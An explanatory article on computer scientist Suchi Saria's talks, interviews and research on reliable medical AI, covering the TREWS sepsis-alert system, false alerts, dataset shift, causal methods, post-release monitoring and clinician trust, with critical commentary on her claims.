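# Suchi Saria's talks, interviews and press appearances on trustworthy AI in medicine

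## Who is Suchi Saria, and where has she spoken about AI in medicine?

Suchi Saria is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. She works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs find patterns in data, and applies it to hospital care. Her best-known project, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), analyzes patients' electronic health records and warns staff of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Saria is also the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which sells hospitals software that grew out of this research.

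Saria had given more than 80 invited talks by 2018, according to the biography attached to *Augmenting Clinical Intelligence with Machine Intelligence* (2018), her talk at a machine-learning conference. Five years later, ViVE's *Suchi Saria, PhD*, a speaker page for a health-technology conference, put the number above 300. She gave most of the later talks while she was both a professor and the head of a company with a product in the field she was describing.

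### Career

Saria grew up in India and took up AI research early. At Stanford, where Daphne Koller supervised her doctorate, she worked on getting robots to do tasks such as holding or juggling a ball. In What's Your Problem's *Using AI to Help Doctors Save Lives* (2024), a podcast interview, she said that a friend who treated premature babies drew her into medicine. Monitors in the newborn intensive care unit recorded heart rate and oxygen levels continuously, but hospitals usually kept only fifteen-minute averages. Because storage cost money, people were asking whether to throw the detailed data away after 48 hours. This baffled Saria, who knew how much online shops learned from a customer's clicks.

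Saria and her colleagues at Stanford wanted to predict which babies would develop complications. The existing measure was the Apgar score, which the physician Virginia Apgar based on five quick observations at birth. The group combined signals that monitors already collected into a new score, which by Saria's account predicted complications much better than Apgar's. Journalists covered it and Stanford featured it in its fundraising, but there was, she said, "no natural mechanism for implementing it in practice". Hospitals lacked the infrastructure to run the score, nobody knew how to get physicians to trust it or how to use it beyond one hospital, and it was unclear who would pay. Venture capitalists near the campus still offered her money to start a company. After six months of talking to hospitals, she decided it was too early, since many were still adjusting to electronic records.

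Saria told this story more than a decade after the events, and the obstacles she listed are the ones her company set out to remove, so she may have simplified it in hindsight. The score was promising but had no route to the bedside, which explains a good deal of what she did next.

She joined Johns Hopkins in 2012 and says she was drawn by its work on how care reaches patients as well as on new drugs and devices. She saw diagnostic errors as a natural target for AI and chose sepsis as the test case. She says her nephew's death from sepsis was her personal reason for turning research papers into something hospitals could use. In 2018 she began work on Bayesian Health. By then most hospitals had finished installing electronic records, and she thought the AI was mature enough. The company has since extended its software to other conditions, including bedsores.

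### Sepsis and the false-alert problem

Sepsis begins with an infection, which may be as minor as a sore on the foot. The immune system overreacts and starts to harm the organs. In septic shock, the most dangerous stage, the patient may die within days. Massive Science's *AI and machine learning could halve preventable errors in medicine*, an article produced with the medical conference TEDMED, cites US government figures of 1.7 million adult cases a year and about 270,000 deaths. Saria put the death rate in septic shock at one in two in an early talk, but at one in three in *AI for augmenting clinical teams* (2024), a lecture at the US National Science Foundation.

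Doctors have treatments, above all antibiotics, that work better when given early. Saria often cites research by Kumar and colleagues, who found that each hour of delay went with a rise in mortality of seven to eight percentage points. The patients were already in septic shock, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of an hour's delay at an earlier stage. The finding is also an association, as Saria said in the 2024 lecture.

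Even trained people miss sepsis. Emily Mullin noted in *Suchi Saria, 34*, a 2017 profile for MIT Technology Review, that no single test settles the diagnosis. Patients often show no obvious signs until an organ has begun to fail, and many other illnesses look the same. Saria has cited a study in which 93 experts, given the same case descriptions, could not agree on which patients had sepsis. She also points to common mistakes in busy hospitals, where staff overlook data, rely too heavily on a first impression or fail to order tests.

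Software can watch every patient all the time, but it runs into a difficulty of arithmetic. Only 2 to 3% of patients have sepsis, on the figure Saria gave in the lecture. Three measures are needed to see why this matters. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system correctly leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, and it is the one that a nurse or doctor experiences. Take an illustrative hospital with 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and a system with 80% sensitivity:

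| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 98 of 980 | about 20 of 980 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | about 45% |

At a specificity of 90%, six out of seven alerts are false because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it. Raising specificity to 98% would remove four-fifths of the false alerts. A developer can also cut false alerts by raising the system's alert threshold, but the system then misses more of the 20 patients with sepsis. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are therefore not very informative without each other.

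Clinicians who keep opening false alerts learn to ignore all of them, including the true ones. This alert fatigue can make a system with good sensitivity useless in practice. For PBS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Spot Hospitals' Silent Killer*, an article for the science series NOVA that appeared before the hospital trials of TREWS, the Stanford informatics specialist Jonathan Chen read Saria's first papers and calculated that roughly two out of three alarms would be false. He also objected that a correct alert is worth little if the doctor has already recognised the sepsis and started treatment. Saria agreed in the same article that false alerts had to come down further before doctors would use such a tool.

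### The TEDxBoston talk

Saria's fullest early explanation of TREWS for a general audience is *Better Medicine through Machine Learning*, a 2016 TEDxBoston talk. She opens with a patient she calls Mrs. Manny, who was 52 and came to the emergency room with a sore foot. The doctors saw little cause for concern and put her on a general ward. On the third day she seemed to have mild pneumonia, and they gave her antibiotics. On the sixth day her heart began to race and she had trouble breathing. They moved her to intensive care only after she went into septic shock on the seventh day. There her kidneys failed, then her lungs, and she died on day 22. Saria argues that Mrs. Manny got the right treatments too late. PBS describes what is evidently the same case, calling the patient "Barbara", and reports that Saria uses it to make the statistics personal.

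She explains machine learning by showing a simulated robot learning to walk. The programmer writes a formula that scores each move, high if it keeps the robot upright and low if it makes it wobble, and the program looks for moves that score well. It can find them by trial and error or "by watching", which means going through data from similar robots and copying what worked for them in similar positions. TREWS can't use trial and error on patients, so it learns by watching. It analyses the records of thousands of past patients for signs that are more common in those with sepsis than in those without.

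Sepsis is hard to detect because the same sign can mean different things. Saria's example is creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys filter out of the blood. Sepsis damages the kidneys, so creatinine rises, but it is also high in people with chronic kidney disease, who may have no infection. A rule that triggers an alert above a fixed level would flag such a patient day after day. TREWS therefore has to interpret creatinine, and every other signal, in the context of the rest of the patient's record.

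Saria then points out, against the fashion of the time for "big data", that a hospital may hold millions of measurements and still have very little data on a patient who arrived yesterday and has had a few blood tests. She calls this "a challenging small data problem". The system has to borrow information from other patients, and the skill is in choosing which information to borrow. The talk doesn't explain the method further, but PBS illustrates the Bayesian reasoning behind it. A doctor who hears of chest pain suspects heart disease far more strongly in a man of 65 than in a boy of 12, and then revises that suspicion when the heart tracing comes back. Bayesian methods do this with probabilities. They start from what earlier cases suggest, update as the patient's own results arrive, and give less weight to unreliable measurements. The company takes its name from these methods, although Saria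 has said that its software does not rely purely on them.

Saria's team ran TREWS on Mrs. Manny's stored data and found that it would have detected her sepsis 12 hours before her doctors did. Saria, borrowing a phrase from her clinical colleagues, called that "the difference between life and death". The evidence does not fully support that claim, because replaying an old record shows when a warning would have appeared, but not whether anybody would have acted on it or whether the patient would have lived. The 2015 study that she cites next, on 16,000 patients, also replayed old records. Nor did she tell the audience how often TREWS raised a false alarm, which is an important omission given the example above.

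She saw three advantages in the approach. The software can run around the clock, it is easier to copy than a good doctor, and it may need no new measurements, since the warning signs are often already in the record. She also thought the approach would work for other diseases in which symptoms and responses to treatment vary a lot between people. Her lab was studying scleroderma, an autoimmune disease, to spare some patients strong immune-suppressing drugs. Colleagues elsewhere were studying which children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could do well on behavioural therapy without stimulants.

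### Later appearances, from prediction to payment

For the next couple of years, Saria spoke largely to technical audiences, and prediction was the selling point. Saria (2017) gave a keynote on medical uses of AI at the O'Reilly Artificial Intelligence Conference in New York, a meeting for people who build AI systems. Mullin's profile from the same year is about how many cases of septic shock the algorithm caught and how early. In 2018 Saria was an invited speaker at two of the main machine learning research conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and NeurIPS. The title of her ICLR talk already paired the machine with the clinician, and at NeurIPS she spoke to a workshop on machine learning for health.

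The change is clear by 2020, when she gave the talk *Bringing AI to the bedside* at TEDMED, a TED conference about health and medicine. She argued that a technology that improves patients' outcomes will not be adopted unless it also fits hospitals' financial incentives. Access to electronic records was another barrier, and Massive Science lists physicians' trust as a third.

Two podcasts for technical listeners interviewed Saria in 2021, the year her company, Bayesian Health, launched publicly. In May, Rashmi Mohan interviewed her about her research and the company for *Suchi Saria* (2021), an episode of ACM ByteCast, the podcast of a professional society for computing. In July, she appeared on TWIML AI, a show for machine-learning practitioners, in the episode *ML Innovation in Healthcare with Suchi Saria* (2021) and discussed why health care had been so slow to adopt the technology.

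Three of the later interviews come from the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in Bayesian Health. The first, *Deploying AI Platforms to Identify Sepsis with Neri Cohen and Suchi Saria* (Agarwala, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), came out in July 2022, the same week that Nature Medicine published three papers on TREWS. Olivia Webb of a16z hosted the discussion, which covered the results and clinicians' attitudes. The other two guests were a partner at a16z and a physician who collaborated with Bayesian Health and now holds a senior post there, so the episode is much more useful for hearing the case for TREWS than for finding criticism of it.

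In 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, interviewers wanted to talk about AI in general. In May, Saria discussed responsible AI and a framework for adopting it in health care on *It's Time To Talk About Responsible AI*, a MedCity News podcast for the health-care business. On 1 November, in JAMA's *Predictive AI and Early Clinical Detection* (2023), the medical journal's editor in chief, Kirsten Bibbins-Domingo, asked her for an audience of physicians how AI could help clinicians make better use of their time. That same month, in an interview intended for start-up founders, she told Vijay Pande, who founded the health and biology team at a16z, that "clinical copilots" would need continuous monitoring and that good regulation might speed adoption by building confidence.

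In an interview released on 15 February 2024 on What's Your Problem, a show for a general audience, Saria told host Jacob Goldstein that she at first saw the work as data and mathematics, but that deploying systems taught her "it's about trust". She also said that hospitals run on margins of one or two per cent, so even a tool that improves care has to justify its cost.

Saria's National Science Foundation lecture of 7 November 2024 shows how far the technical work had shifted too. Michael Littman introduced her to an online audience from across computer science. She began with an article predicting that computing would transform medicine, then revealed that it dated from 1970. Next she showed one from 1994 that gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C. She listed four groups of problems that had held the field back, with modelling first. The others were keeping a system reliable once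 it leaves the lab, delivering its output in a form that clinicians trust, and testing it in real hospitals at a bearable cost.

This was a shift in emphasis rather than a change of mind. The TEDxBoston talk already ends with requests about record access and how hospitals earn their money, and her complaint about false alerts in the PBS article was about adoption. Topics that took up the last few minutes in 2016 became the main subject at about the time she acquired a company whose survival depended on them. That gives her a commercial reason to stress them, and also first-hand knowledge that few academic researchers have.

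By 2026 Saria was talking mostly about what happens after a model works. In May, Health IT Outcomes published the company's announcement, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its sepsis software for sale. In the third a16z interview, *Clinical AI Comes of Age*, released on Audible on 6 July, Saria told Julie Yoo that the largest opportunity for AI lay in decisions at the point of care, more than in chatbots and paperwork. They also discussed regulation, reimbursement and the evidence hospitals should demand. In August, on the Grand Rounds podcast of NEJM AI, a journal for clinicians and researchers, she called a model that does well on past records only a starting point. She argued that whether it reaches patients depends on testing it on new patients, fitting it into the working day,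 getting physicians to use it, monitoring it and funding it. On 2 September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that its sepsis software had qualified for a Medicare add-on payment, which the US public insurance programme for older people pays hospitals for using certain new technologies.

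## What does she say makes medical AI reliable?

Saria gave her fullest public answer in her NSF lecture of November 2024. She named four ways to make a sepsis model more accurate: richer inputs, better labels, learning methods that suit medical data, and monitoring after release. She said most existing tools use a small set of measurements, learn from scarce or poor examples with off-the-shelf methods, and do not change once a hospital has installed them.

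### Inputs and labels

A label is the right answer for a past case, here whether the patient had sepsis. The surest way to get one is to have a physician read the chart, which Saria said could easily take half an hour. A model may need millions of labels, so developers often use billing codes instead, which are the diagnoses that hospitals record to claim payment. Saria calls these codes very noisy. Her alternative is software that replays old records with a human in the loop, and she says the resulting labels are as good as those of expert reviewers.

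She compared models at the same sensitivity, 80 to 90%, and changed one thing at a time. Richer inputs brought an improvement of 20 to 30%. Better labels, without more data, raised positive predictive value by 40 to 70%, and both changes together raised it by 200 to 300%. These must be relative gains, since positive predictive value cannot exceed 100%. If 10% of alerts were right initially, 30 to 40% would be right after both changes. Even at the top of both ranges, the separate gains multiply to only about 120%, so much of the benefit comes from combining them. This may be because extra inputs help little when a model is learning from wrong labels.

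Saria gave no starting value, so a hospital can't work out from these figures how many false alerts would remain. When discussing the inputs, she also spoke of fewer false alarms, which is a different measure from positive predictive value. Her choice of measure is still good. When a listener asked how she compared tools, she said accuracy and other "lab metrics" were not enough. Her group starts from how physicians perform today and asks what would help them, such as earlier detection or fewer interruptions.

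Saria disagreed with a view she associated with Peter Norvig of Google, that the amount of data may matter more than the choice of model. She thought hospital records are so complicated that a method which exploits their structure does much better. Her main examples were missing tests and the treatments doctors choose.

### Missing tests and the choice to wait

In a hospital, a test result is usually missing because nobody ordered the test, but many standard methods assume that results go missing by chance. If a patient's blood count worries a doctor, the doctor will order another one soon; otherwise the doctor will leave it. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that the patient looked well, and a run of repeated tests suggests that somebody suspected trouble. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite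 a study by Agniel and colleagues in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

Gaps also make the patient's present state uncertain. The usual fix is to carry the last value forward, which treats a ten-hour-old result as if it were fresh. Soleimani, Hensman and Saria (2017), in *Scalable Joint Models for Reliable Uncertainty-Aware Event Prediction*, keep the uncertainty and pass it on to the prediction. For each signal, their model estimates a range of plausible values at every moment, narrow where measurements are frequent and wide where they are sparse. Signals that tend to move together help to fill one another's gaps. The model then converts the signals into a momentary risk of septic shock at time *s*:

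λ(*s*) = λ₀(*s*) × exp(γ·*x* + α·*f*)

Here λ₀ is a baseline risk, *x* stands for known facts such as the time since the patient received antibiotics, and *f* for features of the estimated signals. The model learns the weights γ and α from past patients. Adding up λ over the next Δ hours gives the probability of shock in that period:

*H* = 1 − exp(−∫λ(*s*) d*s*)

Since *f* is a range of values, *H* is a range too, and its width affects what the system should do. Two patients might both have an average risk of 30%, with a range of 25 to 35% for one and 5 to 70% for the other. Another blood test will barely change the estimate for the first patient, so there is little to gain by waiting. It might resolve the uncertainty for the second, so the system may do better to wait. Soleimani and colleagues derive a rule that weighs the harm of a late alert against the harm of a wrong one and makes no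 prediction while the evidence is too uncertain. Someone has to choose those weights, and a hospital that fears missed cases more than false alerts would want a different rule.

Saria told the NSF audience that this approach found three to four times as many cases as standard methods at the same positive predictive value. A threefold gain is only possible if the standard methods caught at most a third of the cases, so they did badly in the setting she was comparing. The paper is about predicting septic shock, while her example in the lecture was sepsis. When Michael Littman passed on a question about where in the modelling process uncertainty matters most, she answered "pretty much everywhere".

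Treatments can mislead a model in another way. Suppose doctors worry about patients with a certain pattern of signs and give them antibiotics at once, and most of them recover. A model trained only on signs and outcomes will learn that the pattern is fairly safe. In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) cite a real model that wrongly learned that asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that doctors treated patients with asthma more intensively.

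Saria's solution is to use a counterfactual model, which estimates P(*Y* | *X*, do(*A*)), the probability of outcome *Y* for patients whose records look like *X* if doctors were to take action *A*, whatever they did in practice. An ordinary model estimates P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* given only the records. The counterfactual model works only if the record contains the reasons for the doctors' choices. If they gave antibiotics because a patient looked grey, and nobody wrote that down, the model's estimate of the drug's effect will include a difference between patients that existed before treatment.

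### Dataset shift

A model that does well in all these respects can still fail on data unlike those it learned from. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Samuel Finlayson, Adarsh Subbaswamy, Saria and five others argue that clinicians need to learn to recognise this dataset shift, because regulation is patchy and the users are generally responsible for reporting problems. The letter groups the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour, and it has a checklist of 14 questions. (Saria remembered 20 in the lecture.) The supplement backs them with studies, among them these:

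| Kind of change | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | An intensive care database moved to new software | A model that predicted deaths suddenly lost accuracy, until researchers modified its inputs |
| Population and setting | Researchers took a rheumatoid arthritis model from a university hospital to a public safety-net hospital | Its score for telling outcomes apart fell from 0.91 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
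| Behaviour | Doctors marked skin lesions with a surgical pen | The specificity of a melanoma detector differed by up to 40%, depending on the marker |

According to the letter, clinicians should report predictions that clash with their own judgement, and hospitals should set up a committee that makes reporting easy and replies to those who report. The committee should also consider running a model silently at a new site before anyone sees its output. This is sensible, but the advice on reporting is harder to follow than it sounds. A sepsis alert is most useful when it contradicts a clinician who has missed something, so a clash may mean that the model has failed or that it is working as intended.

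Saria used three examples of shift in the lecture, and the published support for them varies.

She said that around 2016 or 2017 Medicare began to require certain tests as proof that hospitals were watching for sepsis. Tests that had reflected a doctor's suspicion became routine, and a model that relied on their frequency would stop being reliable. A new rule can thus change what a missing test indicates. The supplement's Medicare example concerns diagnosis codes instead. Gohil and colleagues found that after new codes and payment categories came in, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold while reported mortality fell. Their study shows how fast a policy can change hospital records and supports Saria's distrust of billing codes. The study of test timing shows why a change in ordering would matter. Neither study describes a sepsis model that failed because of a testing rule.

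Her Covid-19 example is much better documented. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, the electronic records company, because it was producing spurious alerts. The letter attributes the spurious alerts to changes in the patient population during the pandemic, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The account is first-hand, since one of its authors chairs the committee that made the decision. But it covers only one hospital, whereas Saria spoke of an alert that many hospitals used. Epic's alert is also an alternative to the product sold by Saria's company, Bayesian Health, which she listed as an affiliation when she signed the letter.

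The last example was a paper from Mount Sinai in New York about an imaging model that learned traits of the local device instead of the disease. She seems to have meant a study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Subbaswamy and Saria write that the model did much worse at other hospitals, where different equipment and procedures changed how the images looked, including small markers printed on them. The supplement also uses the study to illustrate different rates of pneumonia, so more than one kind of shift was involved. A study of hip fractures by Badgeley and colleagues fits her point about devices more closely. Their model received only X-ray images, but it learned to detect the scanner's make and model and relied on them. Its performance dropped significantly when the researchers compared patients who matched on such factors.

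### Before release: causal knowledge

The simplest precaution is to gather data from many hospitals and keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. Saria grants that this is easy to use, but medical data are expensive to collect, and the developers don't know what they have protected the model against. Subbaswamy and Saria imagine X-rays from hospitals that use different equipment but position patients the same way. A model that works at all of them may still fail at a hospital that takes its X-rays from the other side of the body, and the developers couldn't predict this from their data.

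Saria prefers to add causal knowledge. She said that practitioners tend to find this too theoretical, since nobody has a complete diagram of what causes what in a hospital patient. I-SPEC makes do with an incomplete one, in three steps:

1. Pool the records from several hospitals, tag each record with its hospital, and use statistical tests to draw a graph of which variables may cause which. The direction of some arrows stays undecided.
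2. Declare which variables are "mutable", meaning that the way they come about may differ elsewhere. The graph shows which variables may depend directly on the hospital, and the user decides which of those to worry about.
3. Search for predictors that do not depend on how the mutable variables come about, and choose the one that does best on data kept back for testing.

Such a predictor has the form P(*Y* | do(*M*), *Z*), where *M* stands for the mutable variables and *Z* for other information about the patient. The do() removes the links between *M* and its causes, because those links can shift. If *M* is the ordering of a test, the model treats the order as if an outsider had placed it, so the order is no longer evidence of the doctor's suspicion. The model can still use the effect of *M* on the outcome. Dropping *M* altogether, which Saria described as the usual practice, also discards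 that information.

Subbaswamy and Saria prove that the method is sound, meaning that if it returns a predictor, the relationship it relies on is the same in every hospital that fits the assumptions. These assumptions are demanding. All the hospitals must share one causal structure and differ only in the mechanisms of the declared variables, and the statistical independences in the data must match the true graph. Most importantly, someone must know in advance what may shift. A developer in 2018 could reasonably have declared that test ordering might shift, but would be unlikely to have declared that a new virus might change the meaning of a fever.

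The approach also has practical limits. For some sets of declared shifts, the data do not determine any stable predictor, and Saria said that developers then have to accept some instability. Large problems need shortcuts because an exhaustive search grows quickly, with about a million possible sets for 20 variables. A stable model can also be less accurate if nothing changes at the hospital where it was trained, because it does not use some clues that work well there.

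### After release: detecting change

Saria relies on monitoring to deal with shifts that nobody foresaw. Part of this is measuring how far to trust each prediction. Her lab works on "wrapper" methods, which developers can add to any model without rebuilding it. These methods put a range around each prediction that should usually contain the true answer but be narrow enough to be useful. A range of 0 to 100% would always contain the true risk, but it wouldn't help a doctor. The method must also detect a change after few cases and require little computation. Saria said that older methods achieved one or the other, and that her lab looks for better compromises.

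The standard guarantees for such ranges assume that new patients resemble the old ones, an assumption that dataset shift undermines. Her group's methods relax it to allow for covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but the link between their signs and the disease stays the same, including cases where the system's own outputs influence the data that arrive next. Covid-19 was a harder case because the link changed. The guarantees also typically hold only on average, so a method with a 90% success rate over all patients can have a much lower one in a small group.

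Monitoring also involves spotting new kinds of patients. Existing methods mostly assumed that everything else stayed constant, but hospital populations change even between winter and summer. Saria and her postdoctoral researcher Yoav Wald instead assumed that cases resembling the new group were rare in the earlier data, which she called the "scarcity of unicorns" assumption. If so, a cluster of such cases stands out even as the rest of the population changes. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to larger models and to settings with several known categories. It focuses on new groups that are fairly easy to separate from the known ones, such as an outdoor scene among pictures of rooms. Covid-19 patients, by contrast, set off sepsis alerts because they looked like sepsis patients on the signs the software used, so a detector would need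 other information to tell them apart.

Even after a prompt warning, people still have work to do. Michigan's committee had to decide whether to switch the alert off, and a hospital that wants to retrain a model needs new labels, which may take a physician half an hour each.

### Algorithms as prescription drugs

At the end of the lecture, Saria proposed treating algorithms like prescription drugs. Regulators would weigh a system's benefits against its risks for a stated use, then check whether it works in practice as its makers intended. She had explained the comparison in Chilcast's *Building Responsible AI for Healthcare*, a late 2023 discussion with John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform. A drug's label states which patients it is for and which it excludes. Halamka imagined a heart algorithm that worked well for people with a body mass index below 31 but poorly for those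 above 35, and asked whether to scrap it or add a warning. Saria thought either choice could be defensible, depending on the institution's values, but said a warning fits the drug-label model. To stop developers from building only for the majority, she suggested using reimbursement to reward tools for everyone else.

The comparison also explains her doubts about general chatbots in medicine. The makers of a device that reads retinal scans for diabetic eye disease can test it for that one purpose. On Chilcast, Saria objected to using ChatGPT "out of the box", with no defined use, population or risks. But she expected the same technology to work well in narrow applications that fit the FDA's existing rules.

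A drug stays the same when Medicare changes its testing rules or a hospital buys a new scanner, but an algorithm's accuracy may change. One-time approval therefore guarantees less for software than for a drug. Saria's answer is continuous monitoring. She said that her company, Bayesian Health, first runs its software in the background at a new hospital, measures how it does there, tunes it, and then watches for drift. She argued that small and rural hospitals should not have to become AI experts to get this service, which Bayesian Health sells.

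Saria was more cautious about regulation on Chilcast than in her a16z interview the same year, where she stressed that regulation could build confidence. She praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor has since revoked, for covering more than clinical tools, because badly made administrative software can do just as much harm. But she worried that experts would come up with 200 metrics and turn safety into box-ticking, and joked that there might be more certifiers than people who knew what to certify. She wanted a "learning framework" that regulators could revise as evidence came in. When a listener asked for reassurance that the rules would not stifle innovation, Halamka said he felt pretty good about the process, while Saria said the question was still open.

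By 2026 she had extended the drug comparison. In NEJM AI's *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, she describes rigorous software as a third kind of medicine beside drugs and devices, one that identifies when to act, what to do and for whom.

In her abstract for the NSF lecture, Saria listed AI safety among the open research problems, and in her closing remarks she explained what she meant by it. She said much current safety research is about alignment, which she described as studying whether a highly capable system shows undesirable behaviour such as taking control. She wants more work on reliability, meaning whether a system with a known purpose does what people expected of it in the real world. The distinction is useful in a hospital, where a sepsis alert can't take control but patients can die if it misses a case. But the two fields overlap more than her description suggests,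 because alignment researchers also study systems that do well in training for the wrong reasons. An X-ray model that recognises the scanner is a simple example of such a system.

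## What does she say gets clinicians and hospitals to use AI?

Saria said on What's Your Problem that when her team first installed its sepsis software, only two or three clinicians used it, and all of them worked on the project. She could not understand why it was failing, because the team already knew from old records that the software found cases early, and conversations with clinicians suggested that an early warning would let them change a patient's care.

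### From a minute and a half to three seconds

Saria remembers a clinician asking what to do with an alert. She said to check whether the patient had sepsis. The clinician asked if she was kidding, and whether she knew how many alerting systems there were. Anyone who followed up every alert would never finish the day's work. Goldstein, the podcast's host, compared her software to one more beep among many that everybody ignores, and Saria agreed. Her team had to learn how the other alerts worked before it could show that its own were different.

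The software was also slow to use. Although it was inside the electronic health record, responding to an alert took about a minute and a half. A doctor with ten alerts in a shift would have spent 15 minutes on a tool they didn't yet believe in. The team cut the time to about three seconds per alert.

In three seconds, a doctor can record a decision on the TREWS page by confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it until more information comes in. Making that decision takes longer. Examining the patient takes as much time as before, and a quick form makes a thoughtless answer as easy to enter as a considered one. The three-second figure also excludes the time before anyone responds to an alert. In *High-Value Opportunities for Multimodal AI in Clinical Care and Research*, an article based on an interview with Saria, Borfitz (2025) reports that clinicians at first took up to two hours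 to act, and that this had since dropped below one hour in some places.

These setbacks led her to conclude that adoption is about trust, and she partly blamed her own profession for the lack of it. She said many engineers had told doctors that their systems knew better, but when she looked at how they had tested those systems, most of the claims were not good. Doctors who had heard such claims had reason to be wary of hers.

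Trust is a broad label for what Saria describes. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, lists lack of trust, disrupted workflow and alert fatigue as separate barriers, and the three-second form mainly addressed disrupted workflow. Saria gave a probably more accurate answer at the end of her NSF lecture, when she was asked how she had persuaded physicians. She said there were 15 or 16 hills to climb, including accuracy, ease of use and how the software presents information. Clinicians later entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, but her team had changed so many things by then that nobody can say which mattered most.

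### Reasons a clinician can use

Saria's comments on explanation seem to conflict. On What's Your Problem she agreed that the system must be able to give reasons for a sepsis prediction, and she told Borfitz that its predictions come with a clear explanation. In the NSF lecture, however, she said that clinicians don't care much about interpretability. They need what she calls intelligibility, which means following the thinking about a case so that they can use the advice in their own reasoning. A doctor can do this with a trusted colleague without knowing which neurons are firing in the colleague's brain, and can use a scanner without knowing how every part works.

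The two positions fit together if "explanation" means clinical reasons and "interpretability" means an account of the model's calculations. TREWS gives clinical reasons. Its page lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important ones. To find these, the software replaces each value in turn with the average for all patients and checks how much the predicted risk changes. Blood pressure, for example, gets a star if replacing it with the average sharply lowers the patient's predicted risk. A doctor can use the starred measurements without knowing how the model combines its inputs.

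Her main evidence comes from interviews with users. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), of which Saria is the senior author, is based on interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. None of the clinicians fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. The clinicians still used it, and did not think that knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

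The interviews give less support to the idea that clinical explanations won these users over. Clinicians had little time to explore features such as the measures of importance. Their trust came mostly from elsewhere:

- They watched how TREWS behaved with different kinds of patients.
- Colleagues or heads of department recommended it.
- They read about its testing, and one emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his or her own.
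- They could question the team that installed it and have the alert's sensitivity adjusted.

Saria's comparison of AI to a colleague works better than her comparison of it to a scanner, because people learn which colleagues to trust over many cases and can ask them questions.

Clinicians also wanted to check an alert against the patient in front of them. After their feedback, the version of TREWS in this hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, although Saria had said in her TEDxBoston talk that TREWS caught two-thirds of cases before any organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think the delay probably helped acceptance, because doctors may reject a warning they cannot verify. Developers may therefore have to choose between the earliest possible alert and one that clinicians will believe.

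The study has an obvious weakness as a test of whether opacity matters, because the researchers invited only people who had used TREWS for at least six months. They were unlikely to hear from anyone who had refused to use it because it was opaque. The hospital was also replacing an alert that its staff disliked. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test, even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that such a warm reception may be unusual.

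Other clinicians do object to opacity. *Doc in the Machine*, an article in the medical school magazine Medicine@Brown, quotes Jared Anderson, who directs informatics for Brown Emergency Medicine. His department tried a software company's sepsis tool but never used it to direct care, and dropped it partly because its decisions "didn't make a lot of sense". He said it was very hard to trust a prediction blindly, but he had also seen no compelling reason to think the tool was better than ordinary screening. The company overhauled it in 2022 after studies found that it missed most cases. Clinicians may accept an opaque tool that is usually right, but they have little reason to trust one when they also doubt its results.

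Trust is harder to earn when the AI and the clinician disagree, which is also when a sepsis alert is most useful. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, cites ten studies that link trust to a system's ability to explain its decisions, and two of them found explanations especially important during disagreements. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, users often said that not understanding the AI's decisions was a barrier. The explanation that followed clinical reasoning built the most trust, though it took more mental effort, and an abstract one often reduced trust. These findings support Saria's preference for intelligibility, but suggest that she plays down how much some clinicians want to know.

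Explanations have an inconsistent effect on clinicians' trust in AI across studies, and greater trust is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion.

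### The chest X-ray experiment

Saria distinguishes under-reliance, in which a clinician ignores an AI system that is right, from over-reliance, in which the clinician follows it when it is wrong. Most of what she says about TREWS concerns overcoming under-reliance. An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice, so it could not reveal over-reliance. In the NSF lecture, Saria described a randomised experiment in which she and her colleagues included wrong advice. It appeared in the journal Radiology in November 2024.

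The experiment ran online from April to September 2022. The analysis covers 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were residents (doctors still in training). Each physician read eight chest X-rays with help from a supposed AI assistant called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared its advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Physicians looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which they could accept, change or reject.

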